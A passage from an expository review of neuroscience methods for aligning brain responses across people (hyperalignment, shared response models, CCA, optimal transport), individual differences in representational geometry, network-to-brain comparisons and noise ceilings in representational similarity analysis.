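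Suppose that a model can keep only one of two directions. The first has a variance of 100, of which 10 is disagreement, and the second has a variance of 1. The last term is 10 for the first direction and at most 1 for the second, so minimising it alone selects the second. The full error also includes the variance of the discarded direction, which makes it 11 if the model keeps the first direction and about 101 if it keeps the second. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in film data, where improving the last term alone made the model worse at classifying new data. They therefore minimise the full error.

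Their final version also gives each person a noise variance $\rho_i^2$. If $C$ is the covariance of the shared response and $\mu_i$ is person $i$'s mean pattern, the estimate at one moment works out as

$$\hat{s}=\Big(C^{-1}+\sum_i\rho_i^{-2}I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i\rho_i^{-2}\,W_i^{T}(x_i-\mu_i).$$

People with noisier data therefore count for less, and the estimate shrinks weak dimensions towards zero.

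### A bottleneck on the brain side

The shared response model is a bottleneck because the modelled data $W_iS$ can vary in at most $k$ directions, just as predictions from a 26-unit layer can vary in at most 26. Multiplying by $W_i$ does not change distances, so the RDM of $S$ is also the RDM of each person's modelled responses. This RDM leaves out every difference between stimuli that lies outside the $k$ dimensions.

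$S$ and a narrow network layer are therefore compressions that follow different rules. The model keeps the directions in which people respond strongly and alike, while training keeps what the network needs for its task. Suppose listeners share a weak response to whether a consonant is voiced, and that it is the 60th strongest shared direction. With $k=50$ the model drops it, so a layer that represents voicing will seem, when compared with $S$, to contain something the brain lacks.

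Two compressions can also agree because both have lost the same detail. If each keeps only the distinction between faces and houses, their RDMs will match well even if the full codes differ. Repeating the comparison at several values of $k$, and against the full region, would reveal both problems.

### Canonical correlation and optimal transport

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one person's voxels and the weighted sum of another's that correlate most highly across stimuli. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Correlation ignores scale, so CCA can correct differences in emphasis that a rotation cannot. But it can overfit, and if each person has at least as many independent voxels as there are stimuli, it finds perfect correlations even in pure noise.

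Regularisation limits this. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two people's stimulus-by-voxel tables, and let $F$ and $G$ hold the weights. Regularised CCA chooses them to maximise

$$\mathrm{tr}(F^{T}X^{T}YG)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F^{T}\big[(1-\lambda)X^{T}X+\lambda I\big]F=I,$$

with the same condition on $G$ and $Y$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary CCA. With $\lambda=1$ and as many dimensions as voxels, $F$ and $G$ become the matrices $U$ and $V$ from the decomposition of $X^{T}Y$, and $FG^{T}$ is the hyperalignment rotation. The setting of $\lambda$ therefore controls how far the map may stretch the data.

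Michalke (2025) compared several methods by training a classifier to tell function words (such as "the") from content words and testing it on a person left out of its training. Accuracy was 0.638 with a version of CCA for many people, 0.611 with hyperalignment and 0.508 with anatomical alignment (chance is 0.5). The difference between the two functional methods is hard to interpret because Michalke mapped the new person into each common space with a different procedure.

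Optimal transport aligns two people's brains by finding a plan for moving signal from points on one cortex to points on the other. The plan minimizes a total penalty, which grows with the difference in how the matched points respond. *Aligning individual brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2022) adds a penalty for distorting distances along the cortex, so that neighbouring points tend to stay neighbours. It also allows some points to remain partly unmatched.

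The amounts shipped cannot be negative, so a transport plan cannot flip a voxel's sign. It could not have aligned the two people in the earlier hyperalignment example, where the response of one person's voxel falls whenever the other's rises. This restriction may be sensible, since a patch of cortex seems unlikely to respond in one person exactly when it stops responding in another.

A plan that spreads each point's signal over several others blurs the data, and blurring alone can raise the correlation between people. The 2022 study ran controls to measure this effect. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* recommends testing a method by decoding across people instead, because decoding is less sensitive to blurring.

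*An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding* (Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues, 2021) used decoding to benchmark five functional alignment methods on four public datasets, including two forms of Procrustes alignment, optimal transport and the shared response model. Functional alignment consistently improved decoding, and the best methods recovered about half of the signal lost under anatomical alignment alone.

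Functional alignment also helped in later work on pictures and videos. In *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment*, it halved the median rank of the correct stimulus for people not included in the decoder's training data. *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023) also reports a consistent advantage over anatomical alignment for four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

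### The same stimuli at the same times

The shared response model requires everyone to experience the same stimulus with the same timing, because column $t$ of $S$ must represent the same moment for each person. When this holds, the model works with very different recordings. Heo, Wisniewska and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Semantic Decoding with Shared-Space Alignment for Generalized Neural Representation Learning*, used it on recordings from nine epilepsy patients who heard the same 30-minute podcast but had different numbers of electrodes in different places.

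Heo and colleagues trained a decoder to predict a language model's vector for each word, then applied it to a patient left out of the training. Performance fell only from 0.671 to 0.662, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When they reduced each patient's data to its main dimensions without aligning the data across patients, performance fell from 0.637 to 0.553. To compute the left-out patient's map, they still needed that patient to hear most of the podcast.

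Other methods don't require people to see the same pictures, because they use an image-recognition network as a go-between. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, first trained decoders to predict a network's features from a target person's brain activity. They then fitted a converter for a second person, so that the target's decoders could use the converted activity to predict the features of the picture the second person had seen. Across 20 pairs of people, the converter worked about as well when the two had seen different categories of picture as when they had seen the same ones.

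Using a network to build the common space makes a later comparison with networks partly circular, because the space is already biased towards what the network represents. In *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026) train an encoder for each person that maps brain responses into a small common space, from which a single decoder reconstructs the features of ResNet-50. They acknowledge that the space can capture only shared structure that the network also reflects. When they used an untrained ResNet, the categories no longer formed clusters in the common space.

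Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, align people's brain responses without using shared stimuli or networks. For each of eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, they trained an encoder to give similar codes to repeated viewings of the same picture, using only pictures that nobody else saw. To align two people, they grouped each person's codes into clusters and matched the clusters by their distances from the same person's other clusters. This gave rough pairs of pictures, from which they computed a rotation. They then refined the rotation by pairing nearest neighbours and recomputing it.

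The rotations were tested on 515 pictures that every participant had seen. Given one person's response to a picture, the program had to find another person's response to the same picture.

| Map between people | Needs shared pictures | Correct picture ranked first | Correlation between people's RDMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw responses, reduced in dimension) | No | 0.7% | 0.39 |
| Both people mapped to a network's features | No | 35–48% | 0.67–0.76 |
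| Rotation from unpaired pictures | No | 78.0% | 0.63 |
| Rotation from paired pictures | Yes | 88.2% | 0.63 |
| CCA from paired pictures | Yes | 88.2% | 0.62 |
| Regularised regression from paired pictures | Yes | 88.6% | 0.67 |

Aligning all eight people together raised the unpaired result from 78% to 82%. The first row is a weak control because it uses the raw responses rather than the encoders' codes. The second row illustrates the circularity. Mapping everyone to a network's features makes people's RDMs agree more but individual pictures harder to identify, and some of the extra agreement probably comes from the network.

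Unpaired alignment does not require two people to see the same stimuli. They must still see similar kinds of pictures, or their clusters will not correspond, and each must see pictures more than once. The result also depends on the starting point, so Marcos-Manchón and colleagues computed ten rotations per pair and kept the set that agreed best across all eight people.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) instead averages over ten random starts. With this averaging, an earlier method, apparently that of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, ranked the correct match about 37th on average out of roughly 900 candidates when mapping person 1 to person 2. The paper's own method ranked it about 5th, but did worse than the earlier method for some other pairs, such as persons 1 and 8 (52nd against 39th).

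### A linear or orthogonal map

The last three rows of the table suggest that a rotation is nearly enough. Regularised regression can stretch as well as rotate, yet it identified only 0.4 percentage points more of the pictures. This applies to the encoders' codes, not to voxels. All the encoders had the same design and training goal, and they had already reweighted the voxels and removed much of the noise. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say that they have not separated the encoders' contribution from the brain's, and that it would take a direct test to show that the map preserves distances.

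Other evidence favours some stretching. In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026) applied the unpaired procedure to richer codes. Rotation alone ranked the correct picture first out of 1,000 in 49% of cases. Whitening, which rescales each person's codes to vary equally in all directions, raised this to 59%.

Rotation is also less adequate for mapping networks to brains than for mapping one person's brain to another's. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues fitted maps from four networks to each person's codes. With the best network, the correct picture ranked first in 29% of cases when the map could only rotate and change the number of dimensions, and in 51% with regression. Networks therefore seem to contain much of the relevant information but weight it differently.

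Chen and colleagues call the orthonormal maps "a computational tool" that makes the fit more robust and preserves the geometry of the responses over time. They do not claim that the brain's main response patterns are orthogonal.

### A map confined to nearby cortex

The most constrained maps only warp the cortex smoothly, while hyperalignment within a small region can move information anywhere in that region.

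Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2024), in *Representational geometry, not topography, best characterizes human neural activity*, compared smooth warping with and without hyperalignment. They paired 278 people from the Human Connectome Project and aligned each pair with a smooth warp based on an hour of resting scans. They then used the same scans to add hyperalignment within each of 518 small parcels, and tested how well each version aligned the two people's responses to seven tasks.

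Hyperalignment did better than the warp in transmodal areas, which combine information from many sources, but worse in unimodal areas such as visual cortex, which serve a single sense or movement. Because hyperalignment was applied after the warp, its extra freedom must have made the match worse in unimodal areas. This may be because resting activity contains too little information about fine sensory maps, such as the map of the visual field, to determine the rotation.

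This does not contradict the large gains that Haxby and colleagues found in ventral temporal cortex. They used a film to compute the rotations and compared hyperalignment with anatomical alignment, not with a warp based on brain activity. The best map may also differ by region. A warp might work better for comparing early visual cortex with a network's shallow layers, and hyperalignment for comparing association cortex with its deep layers.

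A map confined to parcels also depends on the atlas that defines them. Barbarant (2025) built common templates from 13 people using 400 parcels. If part of one person's face area falls on the other side of a parcel border, such a map can't move it back across.

### A map that holds for new stimuli

Researchers usually fit the map on one set of stimuli and use it on another. Chen and colleagues repeated the earlier hyperalignment test, fitting maps on a film and then classifying still pictures. For a given person, a classifier trained on other people's data did slightly better than one trained on that person's own data.

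Alignments fitted on small sets of pictures generalise less well. Papathanasiou and colleagues fitted the shared response model and Procrustes alignment on the 872 photographs that everyone in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw, and tested them on 128 others seen by only four people. Agreement between people dropped on the new photographs, and the drop grew with the number of dimensions. They identified another person's response to the same photograph in 21.8% of cases with the shared response model, 18.4% with Procrustes and 46.2% with their own method, compared with 0.8% by chance.

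This shows that 872 photographs are too few, but it is not a fair comparison of the methods. Papathanasiou and colleagues trained their own method on thousands of photographs that only one person saw, which the other two methods cannot use. A long film shown to everyone might have closed much of the gap.

Wang and colleagues tested generalisation further by converting activity between people in different datasets, recorded on different scanners with different pictures. The converted activity still allowed good reconstructions of what people saw. They also converted auditory cortex responses to natural sounds, but the method fell further behind conversion based on shared stimuli when they checked each voxel's responses across sounds.

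### A chosen number of dimensions

No single number of shared dimensions, $k$, suits every purpose. Chen and colleagues divided 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock* into two groups and fitted a separate model to each. They rotated one group's space to match the other's and correlated the groups' average responses to new parts of the episode. With all 813 dimensions, the correlation was the same as after blurring the data by 6 mm. With 50 dimensions, it was 33% higher.

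People may still share more than 50 dimensions. Weaker shared dimensions are noisier, so including them lowers the average correlation even if they contain real information. Papathanasiou and colleagues found that more dimensions helped when they reconstructed pictures from one person's brain activity using another person's decoder. The shared response model's image retrieval rose from 64.3% with 32 dimensions to 83.1% with 512, and Procrustes rose from 49.5% to 81.3%. Their own method rose only from 76.7% to 86.5%, so its lead depended heavily on the number of dimensions.

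A common space can also seem to keep more information than it does. Papathanasiou and colleagues reconstructed each person's voxel responses from a 32-dimensional common space. The reconstructions correlated with the data used to produce them at 0.71 for the shared response model, 0.75 for Procrustes and 0.61 for their own method. Their correlations with responses from separate viewings of the same pictures were between 0.17 and 0.19 for all three methods, so the apparent advantage of the older methods came from reproducing noise.

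### Using one person's decoder on another

Recent decoders turn brain activity into pictures or captions, which tests how much detail survives transfer from one person to another. In October 2026, Jassim and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each of four people. Each encoder learned to predict hidden parts of the brain's response to a picture from the response to another viewing of the same picture, without receiving the picture itself. They then trained a captioning system and an image-reconstruction system on the codes from one person's encoder and applied both, unchanged, to another person's codes.

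| Test | Person used to train the decoder | Another person, aligned | Another person, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption quality (CIDEr) | 0.674 | 0.453 | 0.000 |
| Finding the picture among 300 | 97.2% | 62.4% | 0.6% |
| Finding the brain response among 300 | 97.5% | 71.0% | 0.5% |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote for the same picture. Shuffling the brain responses within one person gave a score of 0.061, so the transferred captions contained information about the pictures. The last column shows that two separately trained encoders with the same design produce codes that are not interchangeable.

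Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer on voxels. They predicted a person's voxel responses with an average correlation of 0.431 from that person's own codes and 0.350, about four-fifths as high, from other people's aligned codes.

Other decoders adapt to a new person with about an hour of scanning, in which that person sees 750 pictures. *MindAligner* (Dai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) learns a linear map from the new person's voxels to those of someone who already has a decoder. The map passes through 4,096 hidden dimensions and still has about 105 to 123 million weights, depending on the pair of people. To fit the map without shared pictures, *MindAligner* pairs similar pictures that the two people saw and corrects for the difference between the pictures using a network's description of each one.

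Dai and colleagues' method matched a picture to the correct brain response in 75.3% of cases, compared with 57.4% for MindEye2, the decoder they built on. *Duala* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 81.1%. MindEye2 reaches 98.3% with 40 hours of data from the person. Dai and colleagues' method and MindEye2 both scored 79.0% on the reverse task, finding the picture from the brain response, with one hour of data.

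Li, Guo and colleagues noticed that adapting MindEye2 to a new person blurred the boundaries between picture categories. To prevent this, they push the similarities between categories in the new person's codes towards those in earlier people's codes. This improves decoding but assumes that people share a geometry of categories, so the resulting space isn't evidence that they do.

### Shared information and shared axes

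Successful decoding across people shows that their brains contain some of the same information and that the map aligns it well enough for one decoder to work across people, but not that each axis of the common space has the same meaning in everyone.

The axes of the shared space are arbitrary, as in hyperalignment, because $W_iS=(W_iQ^{T})(QS)$ for any rotation $Q$. If one solution has an axis for faces and another for houses, rotating both by 45 degrees gives one axis for faces plus houses and another for the difference between them. A linear decoder fitted to either version will do equally well.

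Within a single solution, an axis can also represent different features in different people. Suppose every outdoor photograph in the training set is green and no indoor one is. Axis 1 might respond to greenery in person A and to open space in person B. Their responses to the training photographs would correlate perfectly along this axis, and a decoder that used it to detect outdoor scenes would transfer from one person to the other without error. But a photograph of a desert would produce a response along the axis only in B, and one of a room full of plants would do so only in A.

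Decoding can also succeed when only part of the code matches. A program identifies a picture correctly if the right response is closer than any other, and a few well-matched axes may be enough for that. For participants 1 and 2 of the Natural Scenes Dataset, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues matched two viewings of the same picture by the same person at least 98% of the time, yet the RDMs from the two viewings correlated at only about 0.6.

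Comparing people axis by axis is a more direct test. On the 128 new photographs, Papathanasiou and colleagues found that the correlation between people on each axis averaged 0.64 in their common space, 0.52 in the shared response model and 0.45 with Procrustes. Even at 0.64, people do not share more than half of the variance along a typical axis, though some of that is noise.

A bottleneck unit that follows one axis of the common space therefore doesn't necessarily track the same feature in every brain. To support the claim that it does, a researcher would need to test new stimuli that separate the candidate features and check the axis in each person.

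## What people's brains do not share

Researchers build a common space to capture what people's responses have in common. Anything particular to one person ends up either in that person's map into the space or in the data the space leaves out. Some of it is noise, but some is a real difference in how that person sees or hears, and a comparison between a network and the common space will miss that difference.

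### Location, geometry and noise

Two people's responses to the same stimuli can differ in location, geometry or noise. When location differs, the same information sits in different places in their cortex. When geometry differs, the response patterns relate to one another differently, so two pictures may evoke similar patterns in one person and very different patterns in the other. Noise is whatever would change if the same person saw the same stimuli again.

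A simple model combines the three. Let $B_i$ be person $i$'s table of responses in a fixed region, with one row per stimulus and one column per voxel, and write

$$B_i=(M+D_i)R_i^{T}+E_i.$$

Here $M$ holds the patterns that everyone shares and $D_i$ holds person $i$'s own departures from them. The rotation $R_i^{T}$ spreads the result over that person's voxels, and $E_i$ is noise. Hyperalignment multiplies the table by $R_i$, which gives

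$$B_iR_i=M+D_i+E_iR_i.$$

This removes the difference in location but leaves the departures $D_i$ and the noise. If the departures are unrelated from person to person, averaging $N$ people cuts their variance to $1/N$ of its original size, or an eighth for eight people. Averaging shrinks the noise in the same way, so it does not separate the two.

| Step | Location differences | Geometry differences | Noise |
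|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging one person's repeats | Kept | Kept | Reduced |
| Rotating within a fixed region | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Rotating, then averaging people | Removed | Reduced | Reduced |
| Shared response model, using only the shared time courses $S$ | Removed | Removed | Reduced |

The last row follows from the design of the shared response model, which gives everyone the same $S$ and therefore the same RDM.

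### Telling a personal difference from noise

Repeating the experiment separates personal differences from noise. Suppose that a response has a shared part with variance $s$, a personal part with variance $d$ and noise with variance $e$. Two recordings of the same person have the first two parts in common, while recordings of two different people have only the shared part in common. The expected correlations are

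$$r_{\text{within}}=\frac{s+d}{s+d+e},\qquad r_{\text{between}}=\frac{s}{s+d+e},$$

and their difference is the personal share of the variance. If recordings correlate at 0.5 within people and 0.2 between them, the response is 20% shared, 30% personal and 50% noise.

Feilong, Huckins and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Individual Differences in Brain Responses during Naturalistic Movie Viewing*, divided the variance in a similar way, using scans of 90 people who watched the same 30 minutes of the film *Whiplash* twice, about a year apart. The shared part was larger in visual and auditory cortex, but the personal part was larger in much of the rest of cortex, especially the prefrontal areas. However, they matched the brains only by anatomy, so the personal part includes differences in where the same response occurs and probably overstates how differently people represent the film.

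Representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) avoid much of the problem that people's brains differ in where they encode information within a region, because moving the information around does not change the distances between activity patterns. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people on two days while they looked at unfamiliar objects and at objects that mattered to them, such as their own car or bicycle. In early visual cortex and inferior temporal cortex, each person's RDM was stable across the two days and different from other people's.

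A stable personal RDM could still come from something trivial, such as the layout of a person's blood vessels or a region border that falls in a slightly different place. The best evidence against this is that the inferior temporal RDMs predicted how similar people judged the objects to be and, for personally meaningful objects, what was unique to each person's judgements. They did not predict these individual differences for unfamiliar objects.

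Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, found a link between people's brain activity and their own judgements of similarity for ordinary objects too. Their 23 participants arranged pictures inside a circle, placing similar-looking ones close together. There were four pictures from each of ten categories, and the analysis used distances within categories. One person's distances correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.69 (range 0.54 to 0.81). People agreed least about the most similar pictures.

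In perirhinal cortex and part of entorhinal cortex, two areas on the inner side of the temporal lobe, a person's brain RDMs matched their own judgements of how similar the pictures looked better than they matched other people's. RDMs from early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to object shape, matched a person's own judgements no better than other people's, but they did match the group's average judgements and HMAX, a model of intermediate visual features. The perirhinal and entorhinal RDMs matched neither. A researcher who had only the average judgements would have concluded that these two areas carry no information about how similar the pictures look, although they predicted individual judgements best.

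### Differences that survive hyperalignment

Hyperalignment makes people's brains look more alike. Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*, found that the differences that remain are more reliable than they were before alignment.

One study aligned 20 people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to a common space built from 11 others, using the first half of the film to compute the rotations. It then divided the second half into two parts and measured how similar every pair of people was in each part, within searchlights of 9 mm radius. This gave two 20 × 20 tables per searchlight, one for each part. The correlation between the two tables shows whether the same people resemble each other in both parts.

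| What they compared between people | Reliability after anatomical alignment | Reliability after hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Representational geometry (RDMs) | 0.472 | 0.601 |
| Responses over time, all detail | 0.540 | 0.693 |
| Responses over time, searchlight average only | 0.496 | 0.528 |
| Responses over time, fine detail only | 0.415 | 0.660 |

Almost all the gain was in fine detail, probably because unresolved differences in location make people's similarity depend on what is on screen. For example, if a voxel responds to faces in one person and the matching voxel responds to voices in another, the two will look alike in scenes where faces and voices appear together and different in scenes where they alternate. After hyperalignment, the same dimension should respond to the same things in both people, so any remaining difference should vary less from scene to scene.

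The table of people could be reliable partly because each person's noise level is stable. Someone who moves a lot in the scanner will have noisy data throughout, so their data will look unlike everyone else's for both parts of the film. The data for both parts also came from the same scanning session.

Evidence that differences between people's brains are meaningful is stronger when those differences predict something measured separately. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* used data from 876 people in the Human Connectome Project to predict general intelligence, a single score computed from ten cognitive tests, from each region's connections with the rest of the cortex during tasks. The models were tested only on people from families left out of the fitting. On average across 360 regions, fine-grained connections explained 27.3% of the variance in scores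 after hyperalignment and 17.6% without it. Connections averaged over whole regions explained 14.9%.

Random noise could not have produced these predictions, but stable habits such as lying still or staying alert might affect both the scans and the test scores. The result concerns connections, not the geometry of stimuli. The most predictive regions were mainly in networks associated with self-generated thought, and very few were in the visual system, so the result is weak evidence of how much people differ in the areas that researchers usually compare with vision networks.

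### Gaze and experience

Some differences in geometry arise because people look at different things. Borovska and de Haas (2024), in *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations*, used hyperalignment to compare people watching the same film. According to *Open reviews* (2024), which assessed an earlier draft, responses in ventral temporal cortex were stronger when people looked around freely, but the patterns matched better across people when everyone looked at the centre. Pairs of people differed more in primary visual cortex if they looked at different places, and more in inferior temporal cortex if they were drawn to different kinds of content.

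Two people who look at different parts of a photograph receive different input, so their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) may differ even if their brains process the same input identically. This complicates comparisons with a network, which usually receives the whole image at once.

Where people look during a scan only partly explains why their brain responses differ. Kollenda, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain*, measured where 61 adults looked in photographs, and separately scanned their brains while they kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. People who tended to look at faces first had more distinctive patterns for faces in the right ventral temporal cortex (a correlation of 0.38). Those who tended to look at text first had more distinctive patterns for words in the left hemisphere (0.44). Among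 the 34 who also took a face-memory test, those with more distinctive face patterns scored higher (0.44).

These correlations are moderate, and the direction of causation is unknown. People may look at what their brains represent well, or years of looking may sharpen the representation. Because everyone looked at the centre during the scans, differences in visual input at the time are unlikely to explain the correlations.

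Personal experience can produce neural codes that people share. In *Shared neural codes for visual and semantic information about familiar faces*, Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Haxby and Gobbini (2021) scanned 14 graduate students who had known each other for more than two years. The students saw the faces of four colleagues and four strangers, whose faces they had learned the day before. The team aligned the students' brains using their responses to the film *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. They then trained a classifier on 13 students and tested whether it could identify which face the remaining student was seeing, from an angle not used in training.

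In visual areas the classifier did better than chance (25%) for both kinds of face. In several areas associated with knowledge of other people, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, it did so only for the colleagues. The students' knowledge of these colleagues was therefore partly shared, perhaps because they had many experiences in common. However, the classifier only had to tell four people apart, so the rest of the geometry could still differ considerably from one student to another.

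### A group average that matches nobody

Averaging distances across people can produce a geometry that no one has. Suppose that two people see a red car, a green car, a red apple and a green apple, and that two directions of activity in each brain represent colour and kind of object. In person A, pictures that differ only in colour are 3 units apart and pictures that differ only in kind are 1 unit apart. In person B, these distances are reversed. Pictures that differ in both are $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, units apart in both people. The averaged distances are 2 units for a difference in colour or kind alone and 3.16 units for a difference in both, which matches neither person.

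The two RDMs correlate at −0.38. In their average, a difference in colour and a difference in kind each count for 2 units, so the two features look equally important, although neither person weights them equally. We can compare these people with two networks, one that gives the two features equal weight and one that has exactly person A's geometry.

| Pearson correlation with | Equal-weight network | Network like person A |
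|---|---|---|
| Average RDM | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Person A | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Person B | 0.56 | −0.38 |

The equal-weight network matches the average RDM perfectly but each person only moderately. The other network matches the average only moderately, although it is a perfect model of one of the two people. Averaging the scores over people, instead of averaging the RDMs, gives 0.56 for the equal-weight network and 0.31 for the other, so the perfect match to one person is visible only in the separate scores.

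Hyperalignment does not help here. The best rotation leaves both people's patterns unchanged, and the average of the two sets of patterns is a square in which colour and kind again have equal weight. Real people surely differ less than these two, but a researcher cannot know how much less without looking at individual scores.

### What a flexible map removes

A map that can stretch would make the two people's representations identical. It would triple the distance that colour produces in person B, cut the distance that kind produces to a third, and raise the correlation between the RDMs from −0.38 to 1. The difference between the two people would then exist only in the weights of the map. A decoder trained on person A would work perfectly on person B's mapped responses, and a researcher could easily conclude that the two people see the pictures in the same way.

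Some stretching may be a legitimate correction. If a person's scan picks up one direction of activity weakly because of blood supply or head position, a rotation leaves that artefact in place, and it looks like a difference in geometry. In the study by Jassim and colleagues, whitening improved the identification of pictures across people, but it may have removed artefacts, real differences in emphasis, or both.

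The evidence favours allowing a little stretching. According to *Hyperalignment*, slightly relaxing the rotation constraint improves classification across people, but canonical correlation analysis does worse than methods that preserve geometry unless regularisation keeps its maps close to rotations. Accuracy across people is an incomplete guide, though, because a map can raise it by removing any difference between people, real or not. It would also help to measure how reliable the remaining differences are, as in the 20 × 20 tables described earlier. Their reliability should rise if a map removes only noise and differences in location, and should eventually fall if it removes real differences.

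### One network, different people

If people's geometries differ, a network may resemble some people more than others. Faghel-Soubeyrand, Ramon and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding face recognition abilities in the human brain*, recorded EEG from 33 people looking at pictures of faces, objects, animals and scenes. Sixteen were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Between 133 and 165 ms after a picture appeared, the middle layers of networks trained to recognise objects matched the super-recognisers' RDMs better than the other participants'. A language model's representation of captions for the pictures also matched the super-recognisers better, between about 600 and 730 ms.

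Cleaner recordings from the super-recognisers could produce the same result. Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues reasoned that cleaner recordings would make the super-recognisers' RDMs agree more with one another, and found no significant difference in agreement between the groups. This only partly rules out the explanation, because if super-recognisers' geometries also varied more from person to person, that could cancel out the effect of cleaner recordings.

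A second EEG study found a mismatch that signal strength does not explain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes*, asked people to draw typical scenes, such as a kitchen or bedroom, and turned the drawings into realistic computer images. People categorised images based on their own drawings more accurately than images based on other people's. From 175 to 225 ms, their EEG also distinguished the categories better for their own images, but the EEG geometry for those images matched the last two layers of a scene-recognition network less well.

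A stronger signal should have raised the match, so Wang and colleagues suggest that scenes close to a person's idea of a kitchen activate something personal that the network lacks. They propose training networks on a visual history tailored to each person. Testing this would require a control network trained on someone else's history, to show that any improvement is specific to that person.

Differences between people do not always change conclusions about networks. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared networks with the brain responses of eight people. The similarity scores varied from person to person, but a region of visual cortex that responds to bodies consistently scored high. In each person, networks that were more similar to other networks also tended to match that region better.

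### When the shared part is the right target

Most researchers want a network that models human vision or hearing in general, not one person's. They can reasonably argue that it should model the part of the brain's response that people share, and that a network trained on a large public collection of photographs cannot learn what someone's own bicycle means to them.

People's brains have much in common in sensory cortex. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that RDMs agreed across people most strongly in early visual cortex and only weakly in prefrontal areas. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share a very large number of response dimensions after hyperalignment.

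A group average is a weaker target for association cortex, for personally meaningful stimuli and for fine distinctions between similar objects. In these cases, a model that scores well against the group may capture only a small part of what the region does. The noise ceiling, or highest possible score, also depends on whether the model is compared with a group average or with one person's own repeated scans.

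The reply also depends on the average describing something each person has. It does if people share one geometry and differ from it in small, unrelated ways, as in the model at the start of this section, but not if they fall into distinct types, like the two people who weight colour and kind differently. Checking for types requires repeated scans of many people. The Natural Scenes Dataset has only eight, too few to reveal any but the most common types.

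Trained networks differ from one another, as people's brains do. Even the copies of one network that Lu and colleagues aligned did not share everything, especially in their earlier layers. Testing several copies against several people, and reporting the scores separately, shows whether a match comes from the network's design and training or is specific to one copy and one person.

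## Noise ceilings, and a face network far below them

A noise ceiling estimates how high a perfect model could score, given the noise in the brain data. Without one, a correlation of 0.3 could mean a poor model or an excellent model tested on noisy data.

### From reliability to a ceiling

Suppose that a voxel's measured response, averaged over repeats, is the sum of a true response with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that is real:

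$$R=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

A perfect model predicts the true response. Its covariance with the measurement is $\sigma_s^2$, so their correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}}=\sqrt{R}.$$

If the reliability is 0.64, even a perfect model can be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.8.

Researchers often estimate $R$ by splitting the repeats into two halves and correlating the two averages. Each half has twice the noise variance of the full average, so they correct the correlation $r$ with the Spearman–Brown formula, $R=2r/(1+r)$. Suppose the true response has a variance of 1 and the experimenter averages four repeats, each with a noise variance of 2.25. The two halves then correlate at 0.47, which gives a reliability of 0.64 and a ceiling of 0.8. With a single repeat, the ceiling would be 0.55. The ceiling therefore depends on the particular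 set of recordings and rises as the experimenter collects more repeats.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often mistake the reliability of the data for the highest possible correlation, which is the square root of the reliability. If a model correlates at 0.6 with data whose reliability is 0.64, dividing by 0.64 suggests that the model reaches 94% of the ceiling. The ceiling is 0.8, so the correct figure is 75%. The model explains 0.36 of the variance out of a possible 0.64, or 56%.

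### Upper and lower bounds in RSA

In RSA, the data are each person's RDM, and the score is usually the model's average correlation with these RDMs. Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from the same RDMs, using two calculations whose results should fall on either side of the true value.

The upper bound is the mean correlation between each person's RDM and the average of everyone's RDMs. If the RDMs are standardised before averaging (or ranked, for Spearman's rho), no other RDM can achieve a higher mean correlation. This bound is too high because the average includes each person's own noise. The lower bound is the mean correlation between each person's RDM and the average of everyone else's. It is too low because an average over a limited number of people still contains noise that the true model would not have.

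A simple case shows how far apart the bounds can be. Suppose that the RDMs of any two people correlate at $c$, and that there are $N$ people. The two bounds are then

$$\text{upper}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}},\qquad \text{lower}=c\,\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{1+(N-2)c}}.$$

As $N$ grows, both approach $\sqrt{c}$, the score of a model with exactly the RDM that people share. With $c=0.25$, that score is 0.5.

| People | Lower bound, $c=0.25$ | Upper bound, $c=0.25$ | Upper bound if people share nothing |
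|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
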